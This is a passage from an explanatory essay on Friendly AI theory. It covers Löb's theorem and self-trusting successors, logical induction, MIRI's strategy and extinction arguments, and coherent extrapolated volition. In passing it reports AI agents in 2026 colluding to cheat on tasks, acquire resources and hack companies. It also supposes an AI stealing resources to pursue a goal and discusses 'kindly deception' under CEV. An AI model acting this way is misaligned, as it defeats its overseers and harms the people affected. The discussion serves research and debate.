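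The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber replied that if there is no proof, people can't do much either. That seems too strong, since people often adopt improvements on good evidence, and the Darwin Gödel Machine made progress by testing changes rather than proving them useful. A proof also covers only the world the axioms describe. If the axioms had left out radio signals, a proof about the oscillator would not have covered what the circuit did.

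People often asked Schmidhuber what would stop later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the proof for the first rewrite must show that it is useful for all the later rewrites it leads to. If that worked, it would remove the problem of compounding risk, at least for a machine with true axioms. But the machine would then have to prove something about the proofs its successors will rely on, and it can prove only so much about those.

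### Löb's theorem

The limit comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose an AI believes exactly what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms. We would like it to trust its own proofs, which means it can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" for any statement P. According to Löb's theorem, the AI can prove this about P only if it can prove P.

The reason is a trick with a sentence that refers to itself. Let P be the statement "it is safe to turn every light in the city green at once", and suppose the AI traffic controller can prove that its proofs of P are reliable. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that means "if the controller can prove S, then P is true". The controller can now reason as follows:

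1. Suppose I can prove S. Then I can also prove that I have proved it, since checking a proof is routine.
2. S states that P follows from this, so I can prove P.
3. My proofs of P are reliable, so P is true.
4. I have now shown that if I can prove S, then P is true. But that is exactly what S means, so I have proved S.
5. Since I can prove S, P is true.

The controller has "proved" that turning every light green is safe without using any facts about traffic. The same steps would work if P were "0 = 1". An AI that could prove all its own proofs reliable could therefore prove anything, so its proofs would be worthless. As a special case, if an AI's axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, it can't prove that they are. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from which the whole subject grew.

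The proofs can still be reliable. Mathematicians trust the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, even though nobody can prove from those axioms that they are consistent. But a mind that reasons only through such proofs has no formal way to express the same trust.

### Why the successor fails the check

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of other agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals. Each generation repeats the pattern of the last, like tiles on a floor. In the simplest design, Löb's theorem prevented an agent from approving its successor, a problem they named the *Löbian obstacle*.

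Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed how a problem of self-reference arises in a design much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts suggests other actions, and each must come with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. A simple checker examines the proof. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

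Suppose a traffic controller with this design wants to install a cleverer suggester and leave the checker as it is. This looks like an obviously safe change, and a person could justify it in three steps:

1. The new version will depart from the default only if it has a proof that its action is at least as good.
2. If there is such a proof, the action really is at least as good.
3. Therefore the new version will never do worse than the default.

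The controller can establish the first step by reading the new version's code, but it gets stuck on the second. The new version uses the same axioms, so trusting its proofs means trusting the controller's own. If the programmers add that trust as an extra axiom, Löb's theorem lets the controller prove that every action is at least as good as the default, including turning all the lights green. If they don't, the controller has to reject the new suggester.

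If a mind could check its successor's safety by working out everything the successor would ever do and checking each action separately, the successor would be no smarter than the original. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle*, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed the difficulty of predicting a mind more intelligent than one's own. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers might verify that a drone follows its rules of engagement, but a general has to invent strategies that nobody has listed in advance. *Vingean reflection* is their name for reasoning about a smarter successor in general terms, without predicting its every move.

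Fallenstein and Soares used a puzzle that needs hardly any logic, the *procrastination paradox*, to argue that the obstacle is more than a technicality of formal logic. An agent wants somebody to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It thinks: "If I don't press it now, then next time I'll either press it or have found a good argument that it will still get pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I can leave it for now." Each later version trusts the next in the same way, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't trust its successor like this, so it presses the button. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore has to let an agent trust its successor enough to make sensible rewrites, but not so much that every version leaves the work to the next.

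Fallenstein and Soares argued that Gödel machines have the same problem. A Gödel machine can't prove that a new version with the same axioms is consistent, so it can't rule out that the new version would prove false statements. It can't rule this out for its present self either. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine might happen to "prove" that the best possible action is best, and then take it. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. Schmidhuber's condition for rewriting would still be safe, but a machine that followed it might never rewrite itself.

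### Repairs, and what they cost

The obvious fix is to give each successor weaker axioms than its parent's. Suppose T0 is ZFC, T1 is T0 plus an axiom that everything provable in T0 is true, T2 is T1 plus the corresponding axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can trust a successor that uses T6, which can trust one that uses T5. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no agent has to trust its own axioms. But after seven rewrites the agent uses T0 and can't approve another successor.

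Programmers could start with T10,000 and get 10,000 rewrites. Even the last version would have all of ZFC, which is enough for almost any ordinary mathematics. But after each rewrite the AI could approve fewer further ones, even as it became a better engineer, and the programmers would have to guess at the start how many it needed. Fallenstein and Soares did not find this solution "particularly satisfactory".

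They thought a second repair was more promising. Fallenstein had found an endless sequence of sound theories in which each one proves that the *next* is reliable, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. But the trust covers only certain statements, roughly those that would be proved wrong at some definite time if they were false. "The controller never causes a crash" qualifies, because a crash would refute it. "Somebody will press the button one day" doesn't, because no amount of waiting can refute it, so the agent can't use this trust to justify procrastinating. An agent that discounts future utility can often express its comparisons in the required form, since events far in the future can change the total only slightly.

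*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, describes the problems that remained. An agent with this kind of repair can trust its successors but not an exact copy of itself, so it has a reason to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. An agent that uses another design, *model polymorphism*, can trust a copy with future decisions but not with the decision the agent is making now. Both designs avoid the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but fail at tasks that seem much easier.

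For example, suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem, runs out of memory and writes the theorem in a notebook. A week later it reads the note. It knows it wrote the theorem down only because it had proved it, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true, because that would mean trusting its own proofs. It has to prove the theorem again. (The logician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent could *act* on such a statement without strictly believing it. This helps with the notebook but not with successors.) Similarly, if the agent sees a copy of itself that has already worked out what to do in the same situation, it can't use the copy's answer.

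One commenter on the notes thought the agent was right not to imitate. An agent told that it was about to take some action might reason that it only takes safe actions, conclude that this one was safe, and take it, whatever it was. Somebody has to have checked that the action is safe. The author then specified that the copy had reached its decision by itself. This answers the objection, but it means the agent also has to know where the decision came from.

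By 2015 Fallenstein and Soares were presenting all of this as a simplified model. In a report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they granted that real agents were unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because proofs were the best available formal model of how an agent could reason about a successor in general terms.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

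A person who can't prove that a colleague is reliable may still be 99% confident of it. MIRI's researchers wanted machines to have similar confidence without proof. But ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which real reasoners don't. A programmer, for example, can know every line of a program and still be unsure what it will print.

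In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI presented an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a logical language and improves these probabilities the longer it runs. They explained it as a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm will buy or sell shares at a price equal to its probability for the statement, such as 50 cents for a probability of 50%. It is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it over time.

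This makes the probabilities sensible. For example, about one in ten decimal digits of π seems to be a 7, and nobody knows a shortcut for finding distant digits such as the trillionth. If the algorithm kept pricing statements such as "the trillionth decimal digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could sell shares in them forever, receiving 20 cents for each and paying out 10 cents on average. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price these statements at about 10 cents until it has time to work out the digits.

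The same condition applies to statements about the algorithm itself, and it learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". An agent that only used proofs could not do this. Löb's theorem concerns certainty, so a reasoner that stops slightly short of certainty can trust its own reasoning without contradiction.

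Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't solve every problem, though. An earlier probabilistic system, which Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Logical induction guarantees that beliefs become good eventually, but not by any particular date. The early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for an AI whose first few rewrites affect all the rest. Relying on probabilities also brings back the risk that made people want proofs. If an AI is 99.9% sure that each successor will keep its goals, and that probability is accurate, the goals have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.

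### Results from 2025 and 2026

Logical induction describes how an agent should form beliefs, but not how it should act on them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied the second problem in *Understanding Trust*. They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not modify that version given the chance, and they asked when an agent that maximizes expected utility would trust itself in this sense.

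An agent often wouldn't make the choice its earlier self would have wanted, as the following example shows. A being that can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. After heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that reconsiders then will refuse. Its earlier self would therefore have wanted to reprogram it. The two versions have the same goal but disagree because the later one knows how the coin landed.

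Demski and colleagues used *updateless decision theory*, a proposal by Wei Dai in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. Such an agent pays the $10. They proved that if it chooses a plan for every possible situation at once, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, provided that its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. The proof takes a few lines, but it does not address trust in a smarter successor, because an agent that has planned everything in advance has none. Demski and colleagues did not find the result very satisfying.

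They also proved a version for an agent that makes one decision at a time and doesn't know what its later choices will be. This fits the Vingean principle better but requires very restrictive assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent also has to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues, who called their results sketches, compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

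*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated note on a personal website, relaxes the chess assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to some amount ε. It finds that the agent may then prefer to modify itself, but by at most ε, so the error doesn't grow within that one decision. To remove this preference completely, the agent would have to learn to judge its later choices with an error that shrinks to zero, and the note does not guarantee that it can.

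People who build self-improving programs have mostly not relied on proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues try to approximate the Gödel machine with coding agents that edit their own code. They found that an agent's score on programming tests can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. A proof in the original Gödel machine would have had to cover those descendants, while a test score covers only the agent that took the test.

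Checking also becomes harder once the checker can change. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises the way it improves itself, earlier verification may no longer apply. If a traffic-control system passes a safety review and then rewrites the procedure that reviews its updates, somebody has to review the new procedure too. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, plans to study the related problem of whether a guarantee for one component still holds when engineers combine it with other models, tools and people. Its founders include cryptographers, who have long experience with insecure systems built from secure parts.

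### What a proof would leave out

Critics of MIRI's program doubted that it had much to do with real AI. In October 2013, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei often said to one another that MIRI was following a bad strategy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Steinhardt disputed that AI researchers recognized reasoning about oneself as an important problem.

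The objection has become stronger since then. A modern language model contains no list of axioms. To prove that its successor is safe, somebody would first have to express "safe" as a precise statement about the successor's billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to do that for something like "doesn't manipulate people". In comments that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI answered that the AI it had in mind need not resemble a theorem prover any more than a human being does, and that logic was a tool for studying the problem. The procrastination paradox supports this answer, because almost any mind could reason the way the agent in it does. But the problem may still be rare or easy to avoid, and most people don't put tasks off forever.

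Engineers also often prove useful facts about software, although no method can work for every possible program. They can do so because they are not part of the program and can use whatever axioms they trust. People might do the same for an AI by approving its checker once and forbidding the AI to alter it. This would avoid much of the difficulty, but the AI could never improve its checker. People would also have to be able to enforce the ban, which Yudkowsky thought impossible with a mature self-modifying AI.

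Another objection is that proving a system's later versions will keep its goal is no evidence that the goal is good. The traffic controller that turns every light red to prevent accidents could prove that its next 10,000 versions would also keep the lights red. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this point, and gave the example of a superintelligent system designed to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects to do it. They treated reliable reasoning, tolerance of human error and good goals as three separate problems, and proofs about successors would help mainly with the first.

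### What became of the program

Research of this kind was MIRI's main focus from 2013. Around 2017 the institute shifted to more engineering-heavy alignment work, and it later made policy and public communication its top priority. Its remaining "agent foundations" group, which studied how ideal agents reason and decide, left at the end of June 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy and that he had not yet found money to continue. He carried on the work outside the institute in *Understanding Trust*, published with Hsia and Rapoport in March 2025.

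Yudkowsky and Soares had by then concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence in the foreseeable future. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) outline the reasoning in *The Problem*, a separate essay that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote. They argue that AI won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods or understanding.

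This conclusion does not depend on Löb's theorem. The Löbian obstacle applies to an AI that already has good goals and wants to pass them on, whereas the newer argument is that people don't know how to produce such an AI. The conclusion is also much stronger than the claim that safety is hard to prove, since an AI can be safe without anyone having proved it. The essay cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on the danger, but his estimates are lower than its conclusion suggests. He has said he would advise governments to assume a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and in 2024 he put the overall risk at more than 50%.

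*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) looks back on the year after the original book was published. It describes how groups of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in the summer of 2026, worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and hacked other companies. This is good evidence that current training can produce goals its designers did not want, but weaker evidence that AI would cause human extinction, since these agents were far from superintelligent.

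MIRI (2026) still held in May that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Its governance researchers want governments to act before anyone does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could continue without a risk of catastrophe. People would remain free to use today's safe applications.

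## Whose values a Friendly AI should have

Even if a treaty gave people all the time they needed, anyone who built a superintelligence would still have to decide what goals to give it. An AI that keeps its goals through 10,000 rewrites is no better than the goals it started with. Yudkowsky wanted those goals to be right and not to depend on who the programmers happened to be.

### Why a short list of values is not enough

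Many people's first idea is to give the AI a few good principles. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, objected that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that we could write everything people care about as a sum:

U = U1 + U2 + U3 + … + U245

Even if programmers transfer the first ten terms perfectly, the AI has no reason to protect anything that matters only because of the other 235. Yudkowsky mentioned *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty.

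Leaving a value out of an AI's goals is worse than giving it too little weight, because the AI may sacrifice it entirely for a small gain in something else. Suppose an AI traffic controller has 100 units of street space to divide, and people would want 80 for traffic and 20 for markets and children's games. If the controller's goals mention only traffic, it will give traffic all 100, even if the last 20 units save each driver just a few seconds. People call human values *complex* because no short rule covers them all, and *fragile* because leaving one out can ruin a future that gets the others right. The argument matters most for an AI that nobody can correct, since a crude list of values may do for one that people still can.

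### What people have in common

In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed basing Friendliness on what humans share. His aim, which he called *programmer independence*, was for the AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

He thought of a person as having three layers. The bottom layer is the complex mental equipment that at least 99% of people share, such as the ability to feel sympathy. The middle layer is made up of traits that people have in different amounts, such as the strength of a particular emotion. The top layer is personality, including a person's own beliefs and ideas. The AI would base its values on the two lower layers of humanity as a whole and set aside the programmers' personalities.

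To combine people's preferences, he imagined each one as a cloud of more or less satisfactory outcomes and overlaid the clouds. Selfish wishes mostly cancel out, because each person's cloud centers on somebody different. Wishes for everyone's good overlap and reinforce one another.

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea of fairness behind this with two children arguing over a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should each get half. Splitting the difference would give him three-quarters and her one-quarter, which would reward him for asking for more. Yudkowsky thought the fair division was still half and half. Similarly, if 95% of humanity agrees on equal shares and each of the other 5% demands the entire solar system, those demands should not change the result. People could compromise on other matters, but a majority would decide what counts as basic fairness.

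The example is easy because neither child has a better claim. If the boy bought the candy bar, or the girl has had no lunch, people will disagree about what is fair, and both sides can appeal to feelings everybody shares. Unwelcome wishes also don't always cancel out. Most people favor their own group, so the favoritism of a majority group's members could add up just as altruism does.

Yudkowsky required the AI's values to be at least as good as any that a living person could work out. He did not require perfect agreement, but whatever still depended on the programmers had to matter very little compared with what everybody gained.

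### Coherent extrapolated volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky had a more definite procedure, which starts from the difference between a decision and a *volition*. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, while his volition is to get box B. A friend who knew where the diamond was would not be helping Fred by just handing him box A.

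*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI predicts what people would want under better conditions and acts where they would agree. Yudkowsky described the conditions in one sentence, in what he called poetic terms, and then explained each clause.

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | People have the relevant facts, such as which box holds the diamond. |
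| "thought faster" | They have had more time and intelligence to think. After another week, somebody might see a much simpler way to reach a banana. |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | They have changed the parts of themselves that they would like to change. |
| "had grown up farther together" | They have influenced one another along the way, instead of each deciding alone in a padded cell. |
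| "converges rather than diverges" | Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI leaves the options open. |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Wishes have more effect when they support one another. |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | People have a say in which of their own desires should count. |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself. |

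The clauses about people knowing more, thinking faster, becoming more like the people they wish they were and growing up together describe an imagined self-transformation that nobody actually has to undergo. The AI works out what people would want after such a change, and then acts for the people who exist now.

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. If the distance is short, you would readily agree with the wish; if medium, you would need a long education first; and if long, you would find it incomprehensible.

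*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a minority's strong, clear wish can outweigh a majority's weak, muddled one. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but invented numbers can illustrate this. If 60% of people have a wish of strength 1 and muddle halves its weight, it scores 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30. If 10% have a clear opposing wish of strength 8, it outweighs the first with a score of 10 × 8 = 80.

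He also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will adore cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now. But it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes.

Yudkowsky called CEV an *initial dynamic*, meaning a first procedure for asking people what procedure they would prefer. It might produce a constitution, or no AI at all. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that the rules about how much agreement the AI needs might be a mistake at this first stage, because people would have to compromise even about how to stop compromising.

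### A wish that Fred would disown

Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. If Fred learned more, he would stop believing in celestial beings, but his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger. Without the hatred, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead.

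Fred wants to kill Steve, but his extrapolated wish is not to. Yudkowsky would go by the extrapolated wish, which he placed at a medium distance from Fred's present one. The difference depends mostly on imagining Fred as the person he wishes he were, since if he only knew more and thought faster, he might still want to kill Steve and plan it better.

The result also depends on Fred's own wish to hate less. If he were proud of his hatred, the AI might not find this conflict within him, though Steve and most other people would presumably object to the murder. (Yudkowsky added that he would refuse to kill Steve for Fred in any case.)

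### Would people agree?

Yudkowsky had reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which the extrapolation would remove. Hatreds, such as those between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, also tend to block each other. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everybody, so their wishes could reinforce each other.

Keiper and Schulman (2011), in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Friendly AI theorists had ignored the hard questions of ethics. To guarantee that a robot acts well, they argued, people would first have to agree on the best ethical system, which they have failed to do in more than two thousand years of trying. They imagined a robot babysitter deciding whether a child may have ice cream. It would need to know about medicine, child psychology and the law, as well as what the parents want.

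In a harder case, an armed robot sees one person about to shoot another and can stop it only by shooting the gunman. The gunman might be a police officer, or the intended victim might be a threat to others. More computing power would help the robot predict the possible outcomes, but not decide how to value them. Keiper and Schulman concluded that moral reasoning will always be "essential but unfinished".

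CEV answers part of this objection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which presents Yudkowsky's later view, compares the programmers to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, but they can agree on one that works out the answer from evidence. Programmers with different moral views might similarly agree on CEV. But people might still disagree about the gunman after years of reflection, whereas an experiment can settle the mass of the electron.

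Yudkowsky accepted that possibility. A reference article also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him explaining that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" and leave acceptable options open elsewhere. In Arbital's example, the AI would save people from a paperclip maximizer but let them choose their own pizza toppings. But the robot watching the gunman can't leave both options open, because doing nothing also affects who dies.

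Keiper and Schulman also argued that a machine without longings of its own could not understand ours. CEV requires only that the AI can predict human judgments, and Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail early and harmlessly if the AI could not do so. But a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person. He hoped a rougher model would be enough, such as one that predicts with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something.

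Some recent work rejects the idea that humanity has one hidden set of values. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to treating morality as something "true and deep" that people need only see more clearly. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes a similar criticism and discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist find that they share a single coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

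In Yudkowsky's 2004 version of that story, the two sides agree only on a procedure. Terrorists writing an AI ask what advice they would give an atheist writing one, and both sides settle on extrapolating the wishes of the whole world. The terrorists still expect everyone to end up Muslim. People can therefore accept the same procedure while hoping for opposite results, but their agreement doesn't ensure that their values will converge.

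### Does the order of reflection matter?

Even one person might reach different conclusions by different routes. Suppose Anna wants to be both kinder and more loyal to her family's traditions, which include hunting. If she first learns how much animals suffer, she may become kinder, give up hunting and decide the tradition was a mistake. If she first becomes more loyal, she may later learn the same facts and think they don't matter much. She would approve of every step on either route, so an AI couldn't use her approval to choose between them.

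A more technical example is a program that asks people to compare options in pairs. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends making such programs follow rules of rational choice that most people accept, instead of copying every human inconsistency. For example, if you prefer A to B and B to C, the program can infer that you prefer A to C without asking.

This lets the program ask fewer questions when your preferences are consistent, but Arbital describes someone with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Here is what the program would infer from each possible pair of answers.

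| Answers the program gets first | What it infers | Favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms | Onions over mushrooms | Onions |
| Pineapple over mushrooms, mushrooms over onions | Pineapple over onions | Pineapple |
| Mushrooms over onions, onions over pineapple | Mushrooms over pineapple | Mushrooms |

The rule makes the preferences consistent, but the favorite depends on the order of the questions. Arbital suggests several sensible ways to help this person, such as offering all three toppings at once or explaining the problem and then letting them choose. These would work for a pizza, but they don't always give the same answer.

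Yudkowsky knew that the order in which an AI asks its questions could matter. It would need a definition of wisdom before it could ask what you would consider wise if you were wiser. It can start by asking what you would consider wise if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask that improved version of you again. Different starting definitions might still lead to different final ones, each satisfactory by its own standard. Yudkowsky said he would accept any of them that led to a good place to live.

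CEV doesn't fully achieve programmer independence, because the programmers choose where it starts. Yudkowsky tried to limit their influence by allowing them about three attempts at most. Choosing one of three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

### Is the improved person still the one who counts?

*Societal and technological progress* also questions whether an idealized person's wishes are truer than the messy preferences people have now. The answer seems to depend on the kind of improvement. Correcting Fred's factual mistakes is fairly safe, since hardly anyone would say he truly wants the empty box, but changing his character is riskier. Yudkowsky imagined a Fred from a remote hunter-gatherer society who has never heard of AI. This Fred would need years of study before he could say what an AI's code should contain, and by then he might reject much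 of what he now believes and be unrecognizable to his present self.

An Arbital reader raised an objection from the philosopher David Sobel that a perfected version of you might find your ordinary life hopelessly inferior to its own and recommend that you die. The reader suggested giving the imagined self only knowledge and skills that you could gain with enough time and resources, so that it would see you as uninformed rather than hopeless. This limit is sensible, but it would exclude some of the more extreme improvements that CEV allows.

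*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that even people's present preferences can conflict. Someone may want to watch another episode tonight, sleep better this month and be a more disciplined person, and it isn't clear which of these wishes should take priority. People also form preferences through their dealings with AI, so a system that aims only to satisfy what people say they want could succeed by changing what they want. CEV is meant to avoid this by starting from people as they are, but the AI still has to choose which facts and arguments the imagined versions of those people encounter.

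### Who is included?

Yudkowsky would begin with the collective extrapolated wishes of everyone now alive. He considered extrapolating each person's wishes separately, but preferred a collective procedure because it could decide to switch to an individual one, whereas separate wishes could not later rewrite the rules that connect them. He also worried that an AI that followed only a baby's own mind might produce a sort of superintelligent infant, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult.

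Arbital gives reasons for not initially including animals or the dead among those whose values the AI extrapolates. Extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences, and if people would decide on reflection to care about animals, the AI will protect them anyway. The dead can't withdraw their support from the project, and living people can still choose to consider them. Young children and isolated tribes are included because it seems unfair to ignore powerless people who will have to live in the resulting future.

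A commenter on Arbital doubted that this group is the obvious choice. Rich people might want influence in proportion to their present power, and people with many children might want votes for future generations. Giving everybody equal weight also takes influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project may need, so it may be a poor way to prevent conflict.

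Including everyone is also dangerous if most people turn out badly. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people care about fairness even after extrapolation, and that the other 80% vote to let anyone create and torture artificial minds. He thought it would be wrong to adjust the procedure until it gave the right answer. The later Arbital article does add a safeguard:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes.
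2. The extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project give a simple yes or no to the result.
3. If the answer is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes vote on the new result. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down.

The safeguard might prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

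Arbital also discusses Nick Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, in which different views bargain and each can spend its limited influence on what it cares about most. A few people who care strongly about animals could then outweigh many who hardly care. In 2023, however, Yudkowsky accepted an objection by Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 99% of people would create a good future, worth 1 to an ordinary person, while 1% would create a hell worth −100. The expected value of failing to agree is then

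0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, which is worth 0. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in return for not creating the hell, and everyone else does better by giving in. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should use this rule. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, perhaps including himself, was "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV".

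People still disagree about how common such wishes would be. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) argued that even the extrapolated wishes of a man who has done terrible things might be acceptable. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure. Nobody has measured this, and a sadist would not necessarily want a hell for everyone. But Cederborg's example shows that even a small minority could matter if the bargaining rules are bad.

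### May an AI overrule what people say now?

Yudkowsky did not want people to treat one another as the AI would treat Fred. He wrote that if a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering. He thought a superintelligence needed a different rule, since a genie that warns Fred and then grants a wish that kills him has hardly helped him.

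He expected the overruling to fade away. As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their extrapolated wishes, until they could simply vote. But the AI would have to judge when they were wise enough, which raises the same problem as the Bayesian Boundary.

As a precaution, he suggested a *Last Judge*, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome once and answer only yes or no. Even a good judge might reject a good future, just as many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage in the America of 2000. But without a judge, people might not notice a technical mistake until it was too late.

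Some readers wanted certain rights to be beyond any vote. Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten such rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would lead to a bill of rights, but he didn't think the programmers should write it.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) takes the opposite view and proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. An AI following CEV would deceive us if it concluded that idealized people approve of some kindly deception, but an AI held to the fixed minimum would not. CEV already relies on accuracy and competence, which people can check now, unlike extrapolated wishes. The people who write the minimum could still make a mistake, but four modest requirements leave less room for error than a complete list of human values.

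### Yudkowsky's later view, and newer alternatives

Yudkowsky came to think CEV was far too difficult for a first attempt. Even "know more" is hard to define for a machine, and an AI that acts on its own without a fixed end is harder to make safe than one with a limited job. According to Arbital, the first very advanced AI should be a *Task AGI*, which carries out particular tasks people give it. CEV would be for a second AI, after the immediate danger had passed. CEV might still be useful before then if rival groups could agree now on what to do later.

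Most current work has more modest aims. *Positive Alignment* (2026) agrees with CEV that people's present wishes can be confused or self-destructive, but it does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It aims to help many different people and organizations pursue their own goals while AI develops.

In practice, developers often train language models on people's choices between answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the assumption that such preferences adequately represent human values. It adds that the usual training methods treat preferences as unchanging and the same for everyone. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids both mistakes, but nobody yet knows how to compute even one person's extrapolated volition.

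## Friendly AI and the human wish for self-transformation

Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would predict what people would want if they were wiser, without actually changing them. But Friendly AI came out of a movement whose members did want to change. They hoped technology would let them live far longer, think far better and choose their own characters. Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to make this possible for everyone who wished it. A person with that much power over their own mind would face some of the same problems as an AI that rewrites its code.

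### Extropians, transhumanists and Singularitarians

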